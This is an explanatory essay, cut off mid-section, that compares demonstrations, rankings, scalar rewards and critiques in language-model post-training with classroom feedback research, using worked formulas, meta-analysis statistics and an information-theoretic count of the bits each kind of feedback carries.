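# What research on classroom feedback predicts about demonstrations, rankings and critiques for training models

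## What do demonstrations, rankings and critiques correspond to in a classroom?

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls this second stage post-training. Much of the material for post-training comes from people, who write good answers for the model to imitate, choose the better of two answers, or write down what is wrong with an answer. Teachers do similar things with pupils, and education researchers have measured for decades how much pupils learn from worked examples, grades, comments and tutoring. Their findings suggest predictions about which kinds of feedback should train a model well. These predictions are inferences, because the researchers studied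 people and made no claims about language models.

### One flawed summary, four responses

Suppose a landlord writes to tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine until one while plumbers replace a pipe, and that anyone who needs bottled water for medical reasons must reply by the Friday before. A model summarises the letter as "The landlord is replacing a pipe, so there will be no water on Tuesday." The summary is true, but a tenant who relied on it could miss the deadline for requesting bottled water. A person could respond to the summary in four ways.

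- A demonstration is a complete good answer for the model to imitate: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1. If you need bottled water for medical reasons, reply by Friday."
- A ranking orders two or more answers by quality; with two answers it is a pairwise preference. Offered the flawed summary and a vaguer one ("The landlord apologises for some building work"), the person prefers the flawed one.
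- A scalar reward is a single number, often 0 or 1, that scores the whole answer. The person gives the flawed summary 0, because the deadline is missing.
- A critique is written feedback on what is wrong or right in a particular answer, sometimes with advice on improving it: "This leaves out that tenants who need bottled water have to reply by Friday."

The same summary wins its comparison and scores zero. Both judgements are correct.

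In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected three of these four responses from the same people. For each of several thousand posts from the discussion site Reddit, a model wrote three summaries. One annotator chose the better of two, wrote a critique of the third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The instructions limited the critique to the most important shortcoming, and 77% of the critiques concerned missing information, as in the landlord's letter. On average, a comparison took 61.5 seconds, a critique 182.5 and an ideal summary 195.5. The comparisons were noisy, with pairs of annotators agreeing 70% of the time on a sample of ten posts.

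### What training does with each

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works on demonstrations. Write x for the letter and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the person's summary. The model assigns each token a probability, given the letter and the tokens before it, and the training program computes a loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61, so words to which the model gave low probability count most. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Pretraining uses the same loss, but Lambert explains that in SFT developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. The flawed summary is not part of the formula, so SFT would proceed in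 the same way if the model had never attempted the letter.

Comparisons usually take a longer route, through a reward model: a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers in the humans' place. OpenAI's researchers used this method to train InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They collected human comparisons between model outputs and used the preferences as a reward signal. The standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

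P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the reward model scores the flawed summary 2 and the vaguer one 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the flawed summary. The person did prefer it, so the loss, −log 0.73, is only 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would raise the flawed summary's score relative to the other's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward model that learns from comparisons alone therefore has no fixed score at which an answer becomes good enough.

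Preference fine-tuning is the general name for training a model to favour the preferred answers. It can use a reward model, or it can train the model directly on the pairs of answers, as in the direct preference optimisation that Lambert describes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works on scores, whether they come from a reward model, a person or an automatic check. The model writes several summaries of the same letter, and the program compares each one's score with the average:

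change in parameters ∝ (score − average score) × (direction that makes this answer more probable)

If four summaries score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The successful summary gains probability with a weight of 0.75, and each of the others loses probability with a weight of 0.25. If all four score 0, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the letter. In the simpler algorithms that Lambert covers, every token of an answer receives the same weight, so the accurate words about the pipe lose probability along with the rest. Unlike SFT on human demonstrations, this training is on-policy, meaning that it uses answers the model has just produced.

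Researchers have to convert a critique before any of these formulas can use it, because it is neither an answer to imitate nor a number. Scheurer and colleagues gave a model the post, the first summary and the annotator's critique, and had it write five revisions. A language model estimated how likely each revision was to have incorporated the critique. The researchers then ran SFT on the top-scoring revision with the post alone as the prompt. The group had already described the same sequence in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), using critiques the researchers wrote themselves. In both versions, the last step leaves out the critique and trains the model on what is in effect a demonstration that another model wrote with human advice.

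In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model makes an attempt, a judge (not a human annotator) generates a critique, and the same model revises. Training then raises the probability that the model produces the good revision directly from the original prompt. This is self-distillation, which trains a model to produce without feedback the answers it gives when it can see the feedback. The weight on each revision is its score minus the average score of the first attempts. Song and colleagues don't subtract the average score of the revisions because, if the critiques worked so well that every revision was correct, all the differences would be zero and the model would stop learning just when the critiques were most useful.

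The conversion step matters because a model can get better at using critiques without getting better at the task. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary RL to the whole exchange, the revisions improved but the first attempts gained little. Similarly, a pupil may correct every marked error in one essay and repeat the same mistakes in the next.

### The classroom counterparts

*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reviews education researchers' classifications of feedback, and three broad kinds appear in more than one of them. Right-or-wrong feedback ("knowledge of results") indicates only whether a student's answer is correct. Correct-answer feedback ("knowledge of correct response") gives the student the correct answer. Explanatory feedback ("elaborated feedback") adds an explanation, a hint or a worked solution.

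| In training | In the classroom | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration before any attempt | Worked example | A pupil can study the method behind an example; SFT raises the probability of its exact words |
| Demonstration after an attempt | Correct-answer feedback | A pupil can compare the answer with the attempt; the SFT loss contains no attempt |
| Ranking | Grade or class rank | A class rank compares pupils; a preference typically compares two answers to one prompt |
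| Scalar reward | Right-or-wrong mark | A pupil can go looking for the error; RL often applies one weight to the whole answer |
| Critique | Explanatory comment | A pupil may remember the comment; a model retains only what training converts into new parameters |
| Repeated critique and revision | Tutoring | A tutor picks the next problem in the light of the last; training programs often draw prompts without regard to earlier mistakes |

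Grades are the hardest kind of classroom feedback to place. A teacher who grades on a curve is ranking, but a teacher who gives 14 out of 20 against a fixed standard is giving something closer to a scalar reward. A grade also goes to the pupil, who may be pleased or discouraged by it, while a preference label is first used to train a reward model. This is as if a teacher compared a few thousand pairs of essays to train an assistant, who then marked everything else.

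Whether a worked example counts as feedback depends on the definition. Mason and Bruning, quoted by Borges and colleagues, define feedback as "any message generated in response to a learner's action". By that definition, a demonstration written before the model attempts the task is instruction, while a corrected version of the model's own summary is feedback. Borges and colleagues prefer a wider definition that covers both: any task-relevant information that someone or something gives a learner. The narrower definition is more useful for prediction because education researchers usually study worked examples and feedback in separate experiments.

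Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, draw much the same line from the machine's side. They ask whether the human is responding to behaviour that he or she has observed. Preferences and corrections respond to observed behaviour, which by construction is the kind of thing the model produces. Demonstrations concern hypothetical behaviour, which the model might never produce unaided. (They list demonstrations and corrections together under the heading "instruct", but that heading describes the teacher's intention and not the timing.)

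Some data fall between correction and instruction. In the study by Scheurer and colleagues, annotators wrote ideal summaries after reading the model's attempts, and were told they could reuse parts of them. This was close to correcting a pupil's work. But the researchers then fine-tuned a model on each ideal summary with only the post as a prompt, so the model received the summaries as instruction.

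### The FELT framework

Borges and colleagues made the fullest attempt to apply the learning sciences to language models. They reviewed fifteen influential models of classroom feedback and used them to build a framework named FELT, for feedback, errors, learner and task. The task has a difficulty, a set of instructions and a closed or open answer type. The learner is the language model, whose prior knowledge depends on its size and training data. It processes feedback through a mechanism such as imitation or RL. Errors differ in type and severity. The right fact may be enough to correct a wrong guess, while a systematic mistake needs more insistent correction. Feedback has a source, a timing and a content.

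They divide the content into four areas, which the landlord's letter can illustrate. "You left out the deadline" describes the learner's status. The complete good summary shows the goal. "Add the date by which tenants must reply" is a procedural instruction for the next attempt. "A summary of a letter should include anything the reader has to do" is peripheral, since it clarifies the task without judging the answer. Annotators seldom separate these, and a collection of critiques may mix all four. When training on critiques succeeds, it is therefore hard to tell which part of a critique helped.

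The framework leaves out several characteristics of pupils for which Borges and colleagues found no current counterpart in language models: emotional reactions, competing motives such as wanting to look competent, and a sense of control over the task. The source of feedback also matters in a classroom, because pupils may trust a teacher more than a classmate, but a language model has only the information about the source that the prompt contains.

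They also describe FELT as "only theoretically grounded at the moment". They had not tested whether timing matters for models, or whether varying feedback along their ten dimensions (level of detail, tone and so on) changes what a model learns. They suggest that if a component fails such a test, models and people may learn differently in that respect. It makes sense to treat all the correspondences in the table the same way, as hypotheses about learning that so far rest on resemblance.

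### Why the numbers do not carry across

Education researchers often report results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread. Suppose one class receives comments on its summaries and a parallel class receives only marks. On a later test out of 100, the first class averages 68 and the second 62, with a standard deviation of 12 in each. Then d = (68 − 62) / 12 = 0.5. If the results follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the class with comments outscores about 69% of the other class. With a standard deviation of 24, the same six points would give a d of 0.25. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) pooled 435 studies and found an average d of 0.48 for feedback, with large differences between studies.

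Now suppose that training on critiques raises a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, from 62% to 68%. The gain is again six points, but there is no class of pupils whose spread could go in the denominator. One could divide by the standard deviation across questions, each scored 0 or 1, which is about 0.48 and gives a "d" of 0.13. Or one could repeat the training several times and divide by the standard deviation across runs. If that were one percentage point, "d" would be 6. Neither figure is comparable to the 0.5 for the two classes, and the choice of denominator changes "d" almost fiftyfold. The amount of feedback also differs, since Scheurer and colleagues trained on up to 5,000 samples, far more than any pupil could receive in a classroom experiment.

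Only orderings and interactions can be carried over from classroom research to model training. An ordering is a claim such as "explanatory comments teach more than right-or-wrong marks". An interaction is a claim that an effect depends on something else, such as "worked examples help beginners more than advanced pupils". Researchers can test both kinds of claim on a model without converting units.

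Interactions still need care, because which group benefits more can depend on the scale. Suppose worked examples lift beginners from 50% to 70% and advanced pupils from 90% to 95%. The beginners gain four times as many percentage points, but the advanced pupils reduce their errors by a larger share, 50% compared with 40%. A full reversal, in which examples help beginners and hold advanced pupils back, appears on any such scale, so it is the safest kind of interaction to carry from a classroom to a model.

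## Which kinds of feedback help students most?

Education researchers have run hundreds of experiments on feedback, many of them small. They combine the results using meta-analysis, which means converting each study's result into an effect size and averaging the effect sizes, with more weight given to the more precise studies. Averaging each kind of feedback separately lets them order the kinds by how much they help students, and we need that order to make predictions about model training. In most of the recent meta-analyses, explanations help more than correct answers, and correct answers help more than marks alone. The meta-analyses agree much less about how large the effects are.

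### Three questions and four levels

*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) sets out a model that later researchers have used to sort feedback into kinds. In this model, feedback is meant to narrow the gap between a student's current understanding or performance and a goal. To do this, it answers three questions: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? A pupil learning to add fractions needs to know what a correct addition involves, how the latest attempt compares with it, and what to do differently next time.

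Each answer can address one of four levels. Suppose the pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and writes 2/5.

- The task level concerns how well the pupil did the task: "That's wrong. The answer is 5/6."
- The process level concerns the method: "You added the tops and then the bottoms. Turn both fractions into sixths first."
- The self-regulation level concerns how the pupil checks and directs the work: "Before you move on, ask whether your answer makes sense. Can a half plus something come to less than a half?"
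- The self level concerns the pupil as a person: "You're a clever girl."

Right-or-wrong and correct-answer feedback are at the task level, while an explanation usually extends to the process level. In the evidence Hattie and Timperley collected, information about a task and how to do it better had the largest effects. Praise had an average effect of only 0.14, which they attributed to how little information about the task it gives a student.

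They also argue that feedback works best when a student has misunderstood something, and poorly when the student doesn't understand it at all. A comment can correct the wrong method used by the pupil who wrote 2/5, but a pupil who has never studied fractions needs a lesson first.

Hattie and Timperley reported an average effect of 0.79 for feedback as a whole, about twice the 0.40 that Hattie had found for influences on school achievement in general. The accompanying table lists thirteen averages from earlier meta-analyses, from 1.24 for feedback to special-education students down to 0.12 for teachers' praise. The plain mean of these averages is 0.53. Weighting each average by its number of effects, where the table gives one, lowers the mean to 0.45. The 0.79 must therefore depend on data or weights that the table does not contain.

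### Going back to the original studies

Hattie later worked with Wisniewski and colleagues to recalculate the average from the original studies. They started with 32 meta-analyses from *Visible Learning*, Hattie's long-running project to average research on topics from homework to class size, and found 732 separate studies of feedback in them. They kept studies that took place in an educational setting, reported usable statistics on achievement, motivation or behaviour, and either compared students who received feedback with a control group or measured the same students before and after. This left the 435 studies mentioned earlier, with about 61,000 participants and 994 effect sizes.

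The average effect was d = 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.62, and 17% of the effects were negative. Wisniewski and colleagues then removed 35 extreme values, which lowered the average to 0.48. The most extreme came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward for correct work, which listed four effect sizes for one experiment on a mathematics test with 20 pupils in each group. The largest was 11.98, which would put the average rewarded pupil about twelve standard deviations above the average of the other group. The original article reported no standard deviations, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out where the figure came from.

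Wisniewski and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.79 to 0.48 mainly to their excluding studies that had missing statistics or did not concern learning in an educational setting. They also counted each study once, whereas an average of meta-analyses can count the same study several times.

They next sorted the effects by type of feedback:

| Type | What the feedback contains | Effects | d (confidence interval) |
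|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with minimal information about the task | 39 | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.43) |
| Corrective | Whether the answer is right, what the right answer is, or how the student performed a skill | 238 | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| High-information | The content of corrective feedback, plus information on self-regulation | 42 | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.15) |

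The numbers of effects add up to 319, about a third of the total. Wisniewski and colleagues assigned the feedback types by reading the abstracts of the original articles, and an abstract often has no room to describe what a teacher wrote on a pupil's work. Two coders separately classified a tenth of the studies and agreed well, and the lead author then coded the rest. Their agreement shows that they read the abstracts in the same way, but the abstracts may still not have described the feedback fully.

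The three rows do not correspond to scalar rewards, demonstrations and critiques. "Reward" here means a sticker, a piece of music or some other treat. A scalar reward of 0 or 1 judges correctness, so it belongs with corrective feedback. Corrective feedback also includes correct answers, so we cannot use the figure of 0.46 to separate the effect of a bare mark from that of a demonstration given after an attempt.

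In their method section, Wisniewski and colleagues require high-information feedback to contain information on self-regulation, from monitoring attention, emotions or motivation during learning, so a critique does not automatically qualify. "Turn both fractions into sixths first" and "This leaves out that tenants who need bottled water have to reply by Friday" would both count as corrective feedback instead. Their discussion describes the category more loosely, with self-regulation present only "sometimes". Under either description, 0.99 is not an estimate of what a critique adds to a correct answer. The comparison supports their more general conclusion that feedback tends to be more effective the more information it contains.

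The other comparisons matter less for training models. Feedback had a larger effect on cognitive outcomes such as test results (0.51) than on motivation (0.33). The effects of written, spoken and computer-delivered feedback did not differ significantly. Feedback between students had a high average effect (0.85), but only eight studies measured it.

### Marks, answers and explanations

A narrower meta-analysis, *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015), used categories that fit the comparison with model training much better. It pooled 70 effects from 40 studies in which a computer responded to students' answers to individual questions. Right-or-wrong feedback had an average effect of 0.05, close to zero, compared with 0.32 for correct-answer feedback and 0.49 for explanatory feedback. Individual effects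 ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so an explanation did not guarantee learning.

The advantage of explanations was particularly large for higher-order learning, which in this literature means applying what one has studied to something new, as opposed to recalling or recognising it (lower-order learning). The computer setting also makes the study a closer match to model training, because a program gives every student the same kind of message after the same kind of answer, without the tone of voice or personal history that come with a teacher's comment.

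However, differences between category averages may not be due to the feedback alone, because the studies of explanations may differ from the studies of bare marks in their subjects, students and tests. A network meta-analysis reduces this problem by starting from comparisons within experiments. Suppose that explanations beat bare marks by 0.3 in one set of experiments, and bare marks beat no feedback by 0.1 in another. Adding the two gives an indirect estimate that explanations beat no feedback by 0.4. The method combines such indirect estimates with any direct comparisons. It assumes that the two sets of experiments are alike in everything else that affects the result.

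Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, applied this method to 163 effects from 77 experiments. One type they compared was answer-until-correct feedback, in which the student keeps trying until the answer is right. For both lower-order and higher-order learning, explanatory feedback was the most likely to rank first, and right-or-wrong feedback was less effective than the other types.

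"Explanatory feedback" covers a good deal, and Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning*, took it apart. They compared explanations, hints and worked examples in 117 effects from 46 studies of high-school, university and adult students. Explanations and worked examples both had significant positive effects. Hints, guidance and cues did not. The most effective arrangement seemed to be one in which students kept answering until they were right and received explanations as they went. Among students with little prior knowledge, plain explanations were the only type with a significant benefit. (The worked examples here came after an attempt. Research on showing beginners an example before they try is a separate matter.)

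Zeng and colleagues' non-significant result for hints gives some reason to expect less from vague critiques than from ones that explain the error. "Something is missing from this summary" and "This leaves out the deadline, which tenants have to meet to get water" are both critiques, but the first is closer to a hint. A non-significant result can also come from having few studies, so the finding does not establish that hints are useless.

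A meta-analysis of technology-rich teaching by Cai and colleagues (2023) found the same order as Van der Kleij and colleagues, with larger effects. *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a review by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, lists effects of 0.23 for right-or-wrong feedback, 0.36 for correct answers and 0.69 for explanations, each based on 7 to 14 studies. The Clearing House gave the meta-analysis 96% for its methods, but for the statistics this score reflects how easy the decisions are to follow, not whether they were right.

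Two other rows of that table complicate the idea that more information is always better. Metacognitive feedback, which concerns how students think about their own learning, averaged 0.52, below plain explanations, so it is doubtful that content on self-regulation accounts for all of the 0.99 for high-information feedback. Mixtures of several types averaged only 0.37. If every extra piece of information helped students, mixtures should do at least as well as the most effective type they contain.

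One meta-analysis found the reverse order. It covered 116 digital feedback interventions from articles published between 2004 and 2019, and right-or-wrong feedback had the largest effect (0.64), while correct answers with an explanation had the smallest (0.21). The interventions taught social and physical skills as well as academic ones, and the analysis did not separate recall from higher-order learning. Effects averaged 0.61 when the control group received no feedback and 0.27 when it received some. If researchers usually compared right-or-wrong feedback with no feedback, and explanations with a simpler kind of feedback, right-or-wrong feedback would look more effective than it is. Adding the amount of detail to a regression that already accounted for the control group and the focus of the feedback (the task or the process, for example) did not improve the fit. This result weakens the case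 for the reverse order, but it doesn't support the usual order either.

Most of these experiments leave open whether it matters who writes the feedback. This matters for model training because a stronger model often writes the critiques instead of a person. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in learning between feedback from AI and feedback from people. The estimated difference was 0.25, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That interval includes both no difference and quite a large one, so the result does not show that the two are equivalent.

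### How far can one trust the numbers?

Effects of feedback vary far more than chance would produce. Meta-analysts measure this variation with a statistic called Q. For each effect, they square its distance from the average and divide by the variance that one would expect from sampling error. Q is the sum of the results. If all k effects were estimates of the same true value, Q would come to about k − 1. A second statistic, I², expresses the excess as a share of the total:

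I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Wisniewski and colleagues calculated a Q of 7,339 for their 994 effects, so I² = (7,339 − 993) / 7,339 = 86%. Removing the outliers lowered it to 83%. Sorting the effects into the three types of feedback still left an I² of 81% within the types. Rewards, corrections and high-information feedback have clearly different averages, but most of the variation is within each type.

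Part of the reason may be that students respond differently to the same comment. *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology* (Daumiller and Meyer, 2026) divides this response into stages. A student has to notice a comment, read it, understand it and accept it, and may still not act on it. Prior knowledge, anxiety and trust in the teacher all affect the response. Models lack some of these obstacles, so the spread of results in classrooms is a poor guide to how much results will vary for models.

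Publication bias is a different problem. If journals prefer striking results, published studies will exaggerate the average effect. Researchers look for this with a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its size. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. When small studies with low effects go unpublished, one side of the funnel has fewer points.

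Wisniewski and colleagues found a markedly lopsided funnel plot, with all of the asymmetry coming from journal articles. Effects from doctoral dissertations showed no significant asymmetry and averaged 0.36, against 0.49 for journal articles. Universities generally require a dissertation whatever the result, so the lower figure may well be closer to the true effect. However, the test had less chance of detecting asymmetry in the dissertations, which supplied 116 effects against 843 from journals. Asymmetry can also have causes other than publication bias, for instance if small studies use more intensive feedback.

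The choice of weights also affects how much small studies influence the average. A fixed-effect analysis assumes one true effect and weights each study by 1/v, where v is the variance due to sampling error. A random-effects analysis assumes that true effects differ between studies and uses 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. For example, suppose a large study has d = 0.2 and v = 0.01, and a small one has d = 0.8 and v = 0.10. The fixed-effect weights are 100 and 10, and the average is 0.25. If τ² is 0.10, the random-effects weights are 9.1 and 5, and the average rises to 0.41. Random effects are the sensible assumption when studies vary so much, but they give small studies more weight. Wisniewski and colleagues used random effects, which raised their average because the feedback literature contains many small studies with large effects. They report that fixed-effect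 weights would have lowered it to 0.41.

Effects also varied with study design, averaging 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in studies that only tested the same students before and after. In a before-and-after study, everything else the students learned in the meantime counts towards the effect of feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues report averages for design and for type of feedback separately, so we can't tell whether studies of high-information feedback used the before-and-after design more often. As a rough upper bound, if all of them used it and no studies of corrective feedback did, the 0.21 gap between designs would explain less than half of the 0.53 gap between the two types of feedback.

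The studies are also old. Their median publication year is 1985, and only 15% of the effects come from the last fifteen years that the meta-analysis covers. A 2021 review by Newman, Kwan and colleagues, summarised by the EPPI-Centre, found a much smaller effect in school studies from 2000 onwards in which feedback was the only intervention. It included 51 studies with about 14,400 pupils, and 40 of the studies assigned pupils to groups at random. Pupils who received the feedback did better, with an effect size of 0.17 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.25. I² was 44%, about half the earlier figure. The control groups often had the school's usual feedback, which partly explains the smaller gain. The review had too few studies of each type to add much on which kinds of feedback work best.

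### The dispute over Hattie's method

Several of the numbers above derive from Hattie's *Visible Learning*, whose method critics have attacked for years. Education researcher Robert Slavin objected that Hattie accepted meta-analyses without examining the studies inside them (Education Week, 2018). Slavin looked up the studies behind the feedback meta-analyses with average effects above 0.40. He found many tiny, brief laboratory studies, some without control groups, and tests the researchers had made up themselves.

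*A New, Devastating Review of Hattie's Visible Learning* (Pedro, 2026), a post on an education research blog, describes a systematic audit of the project that Kalmendal Bruns and colleagues published the same year. They examined 301 of the "influences" on learning in Hattie's database. For 27% of these, the database combined experiments with observational studies. The auditors tried to reproduce the effect size and the other published numbers from the original meta-analyses, and fully succeeded for only 2 influences. The other 299 are not necessarily wrong, because a mismatch in the number of participants was enough to count as a failure, and the auditors could not locate 646 of the meta-analyses. Pedro still concludes that the exact effect sizes, and especially the rankings of influences, are not a reliable guide.

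Hattie rejects much of the criticism. In Elit Law's *Letter to Ms Youmshajekian re Prof Hattie* (2025), his lawyers wrote that he disagrees with an earlier statistical critique by Pierre-Jérôme Bergeron and has defended his methods in a separate paper and in a chapter of *Visible Learning: The Sequel*. According to a reply to critics on Corwin Connect, his publisher's site, the right average depends on context, because a narrow outcome such as vocabulary will probably yield a larger effect than a broad one such as creativity. Pedro says Hattie also wrote in his latest book that he no longer promotes the rankings.

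The most useful reply was the meta-analysis with Wisniewski and Zierer, which dealt with several of the objections, though not all, by returning to individual studies. Where an older meta-analysis supplied effect sizes, Wisniewski and colleagues generally used them without recalculating. They caught the figure of 11.98 because it was absurd, but they would not have noticed an error that turned 0.3 into 0.6.

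These weaknesses extend beyond Hattie's work. *Exploring the methodological quality of education intervention meta-analyses* (Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) found that such reviews rarely registered their plans in advance, shared their data or used the methods that specialists recommend. The meta-analyses of feedback also share studies. For example, Wisniewski and colleagues included the studies from Van der Kleij and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

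These faults would not change the order of the types of feedback if they inflated every effect by the same amount, but a bias in favour of explanations could. Researchers who have written careful explanations may want them to succeed more than they want a bare mark to, and students who receive explanations spend longer with the material, which could help them whatever the explanations contain. The low position of bare marks looks fairly secure, because Van der Kleij and colleagues, Mertens and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues all found it. The lead of explanations over correct answers is less certain. It was 0.17 in one of these meta-analyses and 0.33 in another, small enough for a moderate bias to produce.

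### Two predictions for training models

**Explanations help students more than correct answers, which help more than marks alone.** A model should therefore do best on new prompts after training on critiques that explain the errors in its attempts, less well after training on corrected answers, and worst after training only on scores of 0 or 1. This prediction depends on how far the parallels between students and models hold.

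A fair test of the prediction has to match the classroom experiments in two ways. First, explanations in those experiments often came with the correct answer, so students who received them had everything the correct-answer group had and more. A critique that leaves the model to find the answer is a different treatment, and its failure to beat a demonstration would not refute the classroom result. Second, the amounts of feedback have to be comparable, because the prediction is about the value of each response. A program can score thousands of a model's attempts at almost no cost, so a developer with an unlimited supply of scores might still do better using them.

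**Explanations have a larger advantage over correct answers when students must apply what they learn, not just remember it.** An explanation can add little to an obscure date, because even if the date is hard to remember, the correct answer contains all there is to learn about it. In the fractions example, the answer 5/6 solves only one sum, while "turn both fractions into sixths first" points towards a method for adding any two fractions. If models learn in a similar way, critiques should have only a small lead over corrected answers on tests of facts from training, and a larger one on unfamiliar problems where the model must use a method.

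The classroom evidence that explanations gain a larger advantage over corrected answers as tasks get harder is thinner, and comes chiefly from Van der Kleij and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues ranked explanations first at both levels, which is compatible with a growing advantage but doesn't show one. In an older meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, as Hattie and Timperley report it, feedback of all kinds had an average effect of 0.55 on tasks of low complexity and only 0.03 on very complex ones. The advantage of explanations can still grow if complex tasks reduce the benefit of every kind of feedback but reduce it least for explanations. A test on models should therefore measure the gap between critiques and corrected answers at each level of difficulty, both in percentage points and as a share of the remaining errors. If the gap stays the same or shrinks on both measures, the prediction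 is wrong.

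## How much information can one demonstration, ranking or critique carry?

Classroom research orders kinds of feedback by how much students learned from them. Information theory can also compare them by the most information a single message can carry, measured in bits. A message that the learner had given probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A message with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 carries 2, and one the learner was already certain of carries none.

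The average over all the possible messages is the entropy, H, which measures how uncertain the learner is before the message arrives. For a message with two possible values, of probability p and 1 − p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as either value becomes certain.

### Counting the bits

A pairwise preference has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, and less if the annotator is sometimes wrong. Suppose the two answers are equally likely to be the better one and the annotator picks correctly 75% of the time. The annotator's choice still leaves H(0.25) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which answer is better, so the comparison carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

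More reliable annotators supply much more information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) mentions an influential simulation in which Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% error rate, which gives 0.53 bits per comparison. Real annotators may fall in between. The annotators who compared summaries for Scheurer and colleagues agreed with each other 70% of the time. If each was right with probability q and they made mistakes independently, they would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.70 when q is about 0.82, which gives roughly 0.31 bits per comparison.

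A full ranking of four answers is one of 4! = 24 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. It contains six pairwise preferences but less than 6 bits, because some preferences follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

The most information a pass-or-fail score can carry depends on how often the model passes. Song and colleagues describe the usual signal in RL as "a single bit of information per rollout", a rollout being one attempt. A score reaches that maximum only when half of all attempts pass. If 1% pass, a pass carries 6.6 bits and a fail carries 0.01, for an average of H(0.01) = 0.08 bits. A thousand scored attempts would then carry at most 81 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if half passed.

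Demonstrations appear to carry far more information. Suppose a demonstration is 200 tokens long and its tokens carry 1 bit each on average, as they would if the model gave every token a probability of 1/2. The demonstration then carries 200 bits. The SFT loss is the same quantity in natural logarithms, so 1 bit equals 0.69 units of loss.

### Bits about wording and bits about wishes

Most of those 200 bits concern wording. "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1" and "There will be no water on Tuesday between 9 and 1" are equally good ways to begin a summary of the landlord's letter. A model that expected the first and received the second has learned which sentence the teacher happened to write. If Y is the demonstration and R is what the teacher wants, the total splits into two parts:

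H(Y) = I(Y; R) + H(Y | R)

The mutual information I(Y; R) is the number of bits the demonstration Y carries about the teacher's wishes R. H(Y | R) is the uncertainty about the wording that would remain if the learner knew those wishes perfectly. The SFT loss adds up surprise from both sources without separating them.

A demonstration can contain much more information than it gives about what the teacher wants. Suppose a teacher's wishes about summaries come down to ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include deadlines, give reasons or mention prices. These choices allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. A learner that considers them equally likely has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to learn, so no message, however long, can carry more than 10 bits about the rule. In a 200-bit demonstration, at least 190 bits must therefore be about something else.

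The number of messages the learner needs depends on their form:

- A perfect comparison can at best halve the number of rules still in play, so the learner needs at least ten. It needs more if the pairs of answers split the remaining rules unevenly. With an annotator who is right 75% of the time, the minimum rises to 10 / 0.19, or about 53.
- With only pass-or-fail scores, a learner that tries one rule after another needs about 512 attempts on average to get its first pass.
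- A critique that names one wrong choice lets the learner correct that choice and try again. A random first attempt gets five of the ten choices wrong on average, so about five critiques are enough.
- A sentence that states the whole rule is enough by itself.
- A demonstration reveals only the choices that its prompt gave the teacher occasion to make. The landlord's letter mentions no prices, so even a perfect summary of it can't show whether the teacher wants prices included.

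A one-sentence critique works only if the learner understands it. "Include deadlines" is short because it relies on the learner knowing what a deadline is and recognising one in "reply by the Friday before". A language model may have learned that from its pretraining text. For a learner without the concept, those two words would carry little or no information about the rule.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

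The toy case treated each form of feedback separately, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula can cover nearly all of them. Their paper is about robots that infer a reward function, a rule that scores every possible trajectory (the robot's path through a task). For a language model, an answer takes the place of a trajectory.

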